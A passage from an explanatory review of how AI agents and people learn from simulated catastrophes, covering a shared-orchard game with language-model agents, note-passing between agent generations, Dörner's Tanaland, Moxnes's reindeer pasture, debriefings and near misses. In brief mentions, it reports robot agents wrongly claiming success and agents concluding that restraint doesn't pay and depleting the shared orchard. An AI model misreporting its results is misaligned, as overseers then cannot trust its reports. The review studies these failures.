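Claude Opus 5.5 was the partial exception. Its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and their orchard lasted much longer than the others'. It lasted longest in the second trial, but died sooner again from the third trial on. By then, nearly all the agents had concluded in their notes that restraint didn't benefit them, because the others would take the apples anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

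The agents had changed course for the worse. The lesson was reasonable for a single agent, because an apple it leaves on the tree may go to someone else. But the rivals were four copies of the same model drawing the same conclusion, so each agent's distrust gave the others more reason to distrust. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also argues that longer recall can erode agents' intention to cooperate.

When Claude shared the orchard with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for those models' own teams. It wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

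Agents can also cooperate less after a success. In a second game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing directly. With nearly every model, fewer agents shared the work in later trials. After a good trial, some agents wrote that they could rely on others to clean and focus on harvesting. The agents saw only their own rewards, so they could easily credit a good result to harvesting and overlook the cleaning that had made it possible. When Claude played with other models, however, it kept cleaning even after noticing that one of them never did. This kept the apples growing, but Claude gave up much of its own reward. A single agent could not protect the orchard in the first game this way, because the other four could still pick all the apples.

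Each model played only three sets of five trials in each game. The main comparison has no teams that restarted without memory, so it can't establish how much of the change between trials came from the retained notes. The agents also couldn't talk, whereas in the fishery a conversation led Luke to cut back. An obvious next experiment is to let the agents discuss the last collapse before they start again. No published climate or AI-race game appears to have AI agents restart with a memory of a catastrophe, although people have often played games about shared climate risks.

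### What one generation passes to the next

Researchers can also replace the agents instead of restarting them, and let the new agents inherit something from the old ones. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a donor game for 12 rounds. In each round, a donor chose how many units to give a partner, who received twice that number. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but any one agent does better by keeping its own units and accepting gifts. No pair met twice, so donors had to rely on what they learnt about a partner's past behaviour.

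After the last round of each generation, the six richest agents stayed in the game. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined them for the next generation. The game ran for ten generations. Societies using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and developed more elaborate ways to punish agents that gave too little. Those using Gemini 1.5 Flash built up little over the generations, and those using GPT-4o became less trusting. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

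These are old models, and the game involves no catastrophe. The worst outcome for an agent is replacement, and newcomers learn from the strategies of winners, not from an account of what went wrong. It is also unclear whether success drove the changes, because a model that rewrites a strategy may push it in a direction the model favours, regardless of which strategies did well. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and includes a comparison without selection in its own experiment.

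*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) examined more directly how agents inherit failures, although with one agent at a time. An agent plays one "life" in a small text world without knowing its rules. In one world, pressing a certain button starts a timed operation, and everything stops unless the agent completes it correctly within three moves. The next life has the same rules but a different layout, so an agent can't just repeat a sequence of moves that worked.

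In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learnt less from the notes than from the full history. After eight generations, the chain of agents was at about the level the single agent reached after four lives. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history, depending on the model.

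The main problem was that each writer had seen only the previous note and one life, which wasn't enough to work out a rule that takes several lives to learn. In one chain, the notes filled up with guesses about what had ended each life. Instructions to record evidence or revise the inherited note made little difference. The length limit was not the main cause, because people had been able to state the rules of every world in 300 characters. Replacing the agent did no harm either, since new agents that received the complete record did as well as the single agent.

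Liu then let the writer of each note read the records of all earlier lives, while the next player still received only 300 characters. With the stronger models, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the notes had lost the most. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes contained 47% of a world's rules, up from 24%.

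## What people learn from simulated disasters and debriefings

Psychologists and economists put people through simulated disasters decades before anyone tried it with language models. In some of these experiments, people ruined a pasture or lost a shared fund and then started again, remembering what had happened. Research on debriefing mostly concerns ordinary training exercises.

### A famine in month 88

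The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people govern Tanaland, a simulated region of Africa, for ten simulated years. They had dictatorial powers, and their goal was to make the inhabitants better off. Terse Systems' *The Logic of Failure*, a summary of Dörner's book of the same name, describes a typical run. The players improved the food supply with artificial fertiliser and expanded medical care, so more children were born and fewer people died. All went well for the first three of the six sessions in which players could change their policies. Famine then broke out, typically around month 88.

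Leadership Reverie (2022) quotes a passage in which Dörner considered the famine inevitable because the food supply grew linearly while the population grew exponentially. Suppose a region can feed 1,000 people, and better farming feeds another 100 each year. If 800 people live there and their number grows by 12% a year, the region has spare food for 200 people at the start and 176 after three years. After six years it has spare food for only 21, and a year later there are 69 people too many. A ruler who checks only whether everyone has enough to eat sees no problem until the seventh year.

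Some players avoided admitting failure by changing the goal. In an example from Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a player decides that the famine is desirable because it will correct the population imbalance. This player knew about the famine, whereas the robot agents that wrongly reported success had misread the result.

Tanaland's players could revise their policies during the ten years, but they did not restart from the first year knowing about the famine. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people get into a catastrophe than of what they do after one.

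### Three attempts at the same pasture

Erling Moxnes, of the University of Bergen, designed a task that people can repeat. As Moxnes, in *Are advice adhered to?*, describes it, each player takes over 1,850 reindeer and an overgrazed pasture. The goal is to reach the largest herd that the pasture can feed indefinitely, as quickly as possible. In winter the reindeer live on lichen, which is 24.4 mm thick at the start. Lichen grows fastest, by 5 mm a year, when it is 30 mm thick, and more slowly when it is thinner or thicker. Each reindeer reduces the thickness by 0.004 mm a year, so the largest sustainable herd is

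$$\frac{5}{0.004} = 1250$$

At the start, the lichen grows by only about 4.8 mm a year, while 1,850 reindeer eat 7.4 mm. If the player keeps the herd as it is, the lichen thins to 21.8 mm within a year and then grows even more slowly. Even after a cut to 1,500, the reindeer eat 6 mm a year, so the lichen keeps thinning. This cut only delays the collapse, as does cutting the catch from 15 tons to 12 in the simulated fishery. The fastest solution is to remove every reindeer in the first year, keep 1,056 in the second and 1,250 from the third.

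*Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* (Sawicka and Kopainsky, 2008) summarises Moxnes's experiments, in which people managed the same pasture three times, for 15 simulated years each time. People did worst on their first attempt, when many enlarged the herd and many severely depleted the lichen. They did better on later attempts but rarely found the best solution. Researchers cannot erase a person's memory between attempts, so these experiments have no equivalent of the memory-free retry.

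Better results do not necessarily mean better understanding. Tabacaru, Kopainsky and colleagues (2009), in *How can we assess whether our simulation models improve the system understanding*, asked 16 students to explain the task and their plans before their first attempt and again after their third.

| What the students wrote | Before playing | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to enlarge the herd | 4 | 0 |
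| Planned to cut the herd substantially | 1 | 5 |
| Planned to explore how lichen and reindeer affect each other | 4 | 6 |
| Stated that an overgrazed pasture needs fewer reindeer | 6 | 11 |
| Stated that lichen growth rises with density and then falls | 1 | 1 |

The students dropped the worst plan, and more of them planned a large cut to the herd. But only one mentioned the growth curve, before or after, although the instructions included a drawing of it. Most had learned that more reindeer means less lichen. That rule implies that the herd should shrink, but not by how much, and it doesn't explain why a smaller herd can still destroy the pasture. Some students who had planned a cut and still failed went back to wanting to explore.

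Moxnes found two common mental models behind the mistakes. Many people assume that each herd size has its own fixed level of lichen, so that a constant herd keeps the lichen constant. Removing all the reindeer looks disastrous to them. Others notice that lichen grows fastest at a certain thickness but don't calculate that thickness, even though they have the data.

People can do somewhat better when they know more about the cause. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes), 48 people set reindeer quotas for a Norwegian county in a single 12-year run with no restart. On average, they earned 29% of what the best policy would have earned. Those who had exact figures for lichen growth earned 43%, and those who didn't earned about 15%. A separate explanation of how the system worked had no significant effect. Most people who had the figures still seemed to start from a quota they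 already had in mind and adjust it. The more successful players followed a simple rule of cutting quotas when the lichen declined, but with a delay of about a year and a half.

Direct advice also helped, but less than one might expect. In the later study, Moxnes gave every player two conflicting recommendations. One adviser said to keep about 1,800 reindeer, and the other correctly said to remove them all in the first year. When the correct adviser argued like an activist, blaming greed and overgrazing, players kept an average of 1,240 reindeer in the first year, and the lichen was 25 mm thick after ten years. When the adviser explained the balance of growth and grazing, players kept 1,450, and the lichen was 19 mm thick. Earlier players who had received no advice kept 1,701, and their lichen was 12 mm thick. Robot agents in LEAF used the right diagnosis far more reliably, but no rival expert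 contradicted it.

The reindeer players each owned their pasture, so neither rivalry nor distrust can explain the overgrazing. Moxnes also ruled out these explanations in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, where 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fishing industry, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. On average, they still built up 60% more fishing capacity than they needed.

Practice in a smaller simulation may help people avoid disaster on their first attempt. Sawicka and Kopainsky let eight students experiment with grazing and lichen growth before they took over the pasture. Half did very well on the first attempt and, by the researchers' count, all of them did by the third. Their first attempts resembled the second or third attempts of Moxnes's earlier players. However, most of the students had studied natural resource management, and the researchers did not compare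 them with a group chosen at random.

### A surprise second chance

In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied a shared loss followed by a restart. They formed 115 groups of four people. Each person had 40 coins, worth £4, and could pay up to four coins into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 80 coins, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing it all.

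If each person pays 20 coins, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody pays anything, each has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average, so giving up doesn't lower the group's expected earnings. Falling just short does. If each pays 19 coins, the fund holds 76, and each person has an even chance of keeping 21, worth only 10.5 on average.

In some groups, people chose their own payment each round. In the others, each person programmed an artificial delegate before the game began and could not change it during play. Each delegate was a table rather than a language model. The table listed the first payment, how much to pay in response to the others' average payment in the previous round, and the fund level at which to switch to a second set of responses.

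After the game, participants saw what everyone had earned and whether the group had succeeded. Those with delegates also saw how the others had programmed theirs. Participants then found out, unexpectedly, that the same four people would play again from the start and that anyone with a delegate could reprogram it. The delegates did not learn from the first game, so if all four people had left their tables unchanged, every payment in the second game would have been the same. Any change in a group's contributions therefore came from people reprogramming their delegates.

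People tended to contribute more in the second game if their delegates had failed and less if their delegates had succeeded. In the version where a payment could only be zero, two or four coins, the average fund fell from about 92 coins to the target of 80, which still left many groups below the target. Groups with delegates were no more likely to succeed in the second game, and in the version with five possible payments, only about half of them did.

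Most of these people kept a cooperative strategy and adjusted the numbers. That suits a failure caused by imprecision, which is closer to a slip than a trap. However, an adjustment based on one game could easily overshoot. Tom Lenaerts, who led the study, said in a statement from VUB, a university in Brussels, that delegation works only if people "continue to think actively about how they are designed and configured".

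At first, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with 42 of the 71 groups with delegates. The seven groups that played for themselves and failed paid less into the second fund than those that had succeeded, and were more likely to fail again. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people felt betrayed by members who had paid little. However, people who played for themselves reduced their payments by similar amounts whether their group had succeeded or failed. The repeated failures may therefore reflect who was in the group more than anything people learned from the loss, but seven groups are too few to tell.

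*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with a 90% risk of loss, which makes giving up a much worse choice. Delegation also raised cooperation in that experiment, but each group played only once.

### How a debriefing works

The participants in the delegation study had to decide for themselves what had gone wrong. In a debriefing, people go through the event together in a set order: what they intended to happen, what happened, why the two differed, and what they will do next time. The US Army has used such debriefings, which it calls after-action reviews, for decades, and hospitals and airlines use them too.

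In the reindeer pasture, a player might have cut the herd to 1,500 so that the lichen would recover. The lichen kept thinning, because the reindeer ate 6 mm a year and only 4.8 mm grew back. Next time, the player should start with a herd small enough to eat less than the lichen grows in a year. A player who didn't work out why the lichen kept thinning might conclude that cutting the herd doesn't work.

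*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), also has the team discuss what went well. It advises against blaming individuals and has the leader sum up the lessons and set goals for improvement.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 people. They counted a review as a debriefing only if participants took an active part, the purpose was to learn and not to judge, the discussion covered specific events, and the information came from more than one source. By this definition, a manager who only tells an employee what went wrong is giving feedback, not holding a debriefing.

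Debriefings improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person who was debriefed did better than about 75% of people who weren't. The commonly quoted improvement of 25% probably refers to this rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not to a 25% increase in scores.

A larger meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021), covering 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, found an average effect of 0.79. It included several measures of training success, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

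The control groups generally had no debriefing. Some studies had no control group and compared the same people before and after a debriefing, so they don't show how much those people would have improved with practice alone. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar effects with both designs, so practice probably doesn't explain most of the benefit. But people who had no debriefing may also have spent less time thinking about the exercise. To find out whether the debriefing procedure itself matters, researchers would have to compare it with an equally long alternative, such as another practice run or a written explanation of the error.

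Both meta-analyses found larger effects when the debriefing matched what the researchers measured, such as a team debriefing followed by a measure of team performance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found signs that a facilitator and a clear structure help. Keiser and Arthur found that objective records, such as video, made debriefings more effective, while the effects of other features often depended on how people combined them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found about the same benefit in simulated and real settings, but neither meta-analysis isolated the effect of a debriefing after a catastrophe.

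### Learning less from a wrong answer

Debriefings seem to help people learn from failure, but people may learn little from failure alone. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants. In one task, participants answered questions such as which of two symbols from an invented script stood for an animal. The researchers told some participants that all their guesses were right and others that all were wrong. Because each question had only two options, either kind of feedback revealed the correct answer. Yet those told they were wrong did worse on a later test.

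The researchers found the same pattern with other material. In *Oops!*, Eskreis-Winkler describes a customer service quiz for more than 300 telemarketers. The effect remained when correct test answers earned money. People learned as much from others' failures as from others' successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded from this that failure threatens the ego and makes people stop paying attention.

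In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (2021), Keith, Horvath and colleagues repeated the symbol task with 520 people. When correct test answers earned money, people told that they had been wrong did no better than chance, while those told that they had been right did much better. When people instead started with $2 and lost 50 cents for each wrong test answer, which led to the same payments, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.23 standard deviations to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant.

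Spelling out the correct answer after each guess reduced the gap from 0.71 to 0.31. Keith and colleagues conclude that the effect disappeared in this condition too, but the evidence is weaker because the reduction was not statistically significant. *Learning from failure* (2024) also reports that the original effect replicated in three experiments that varied the wording of the feedback.

A published reply, *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, raises a more basic problem with the symbol task. The test reverses each question, so someone who picked the left symbol as the animal later has to choose which symbol stands for a lifeless object. A person who ignored the feedback may stay consistent and pick the right-hand symbol. That answer counts as correct if the first guess was correct, and as incorrect if the first guess was wrong.

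Suppose that a share $\ell$ of people learn from the feedback in both groups, and that the rest answer consistently with probability $c$. The expected scores are

$$S_{\text{success}} = \ell + (1-\ell)c, \qquad S_{\text{failure}} = \ell + (1-\ell)(1-c)$$

If 20% of people in each group learn and the others are consistent 70% of the time, the success group scores 76% and the failure group 44%, although both learned equally. The commentary also describes an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving people feedback while they answered.

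In their *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures"*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that consistency can explain such results in some tasks. But they argue that it does not explain their original results, because that explanation requires people to assume they should stick to their first guess instead of updating it.

Replications that score the task in the same way cannot settle this dispute, and the results of Keith and colleagues fit either view. In the formula, the average of the two scores is $(1+\ell)/2$, which depends only on how many people learn. Switching from gains to losses did not significantly change the average score. This could be because the threat of a loss made people answer less consistently without making them learn more. It could also be because the threat helped people learn from failure while they learned less from success.

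Even if the effect is real, the experiments show only that people can overlook information in a failure when little is at stake, such as a wrong guess about an invented symbol, not that they would ignore a disaster such as a famine.

### Escaping by luck

Near misses, in which only luck prevents a failure, can mislead people in the other direction. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. People judged the manager much more favourably after the lucky escape than after the failure.

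In another of their experiments, people operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through bad weather or wait. Those who knew that earlier drives in similar conditions had ended safely were more willing to take the risk. They had the same information about the chance of damage as everyone else, but the danger felt smaller to them.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin distinguish between a disaster that did not happen and one that almost happened. People who read that earlier hurricanes had left a house unharmed became less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. A reminder of how close the damage had come, such as a tree that fell just beside the house, made them more cautious. A debriefing limited to why a result differed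 from the plan would overlook many near misses, because they end in the result people wanted.

Lucky successes hardly misled the language models in Nakayashiki's tests. But those models had a long log of each tool's results, while people who survive a storm rarely have such a clear record to compare their experience with.

### What an agent's debriefing lacks

An agent's harness can provide most of the written parts of a debriefing. The log records what happened more completely than a person's memory, as video does for a team, and the agent's earlier reasoning often states what it intended. A reflection covers why the result differed from the intention, and a plan for the remaining attempts, as in VEX², covers what to do next.

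In most reflection methods, however, the agent that misunderstood the failure also explains it. A human facilitator can ask why the team cut the herd by that amount, or point to a reading that everyone ignored. The closest counterparts to a facilitator are the checker in DecompGym and the LEAF researchers who revealed the hidden cause. A good facilitator often gets people to find the explanation themselves. An agent may need new evidence to do the same, as when the robot had to press on a lid it could not see.

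Agents that reflect alone have no colleagues who saw the event differently. Even the five agents that shared an orchard could not compare their accounts of the collapse before they started again.

Ego threat may have no counterpart in AI agents. Agents often blamed their movements or claimed a success they had not achieved, which might look like wounded pride in a person, but misread evidence can also explain it. Researchers could test for something like ego threat by giving agents the same record of a failure and telling some that it was their own and others that it was a different agent's. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's explanation predicts that people would learn more when told the failure was someone else's. If a model did too, the cause could be something like wounded pride, but it could also be that models are trained on a lot of text in which people defend their own mistakes.
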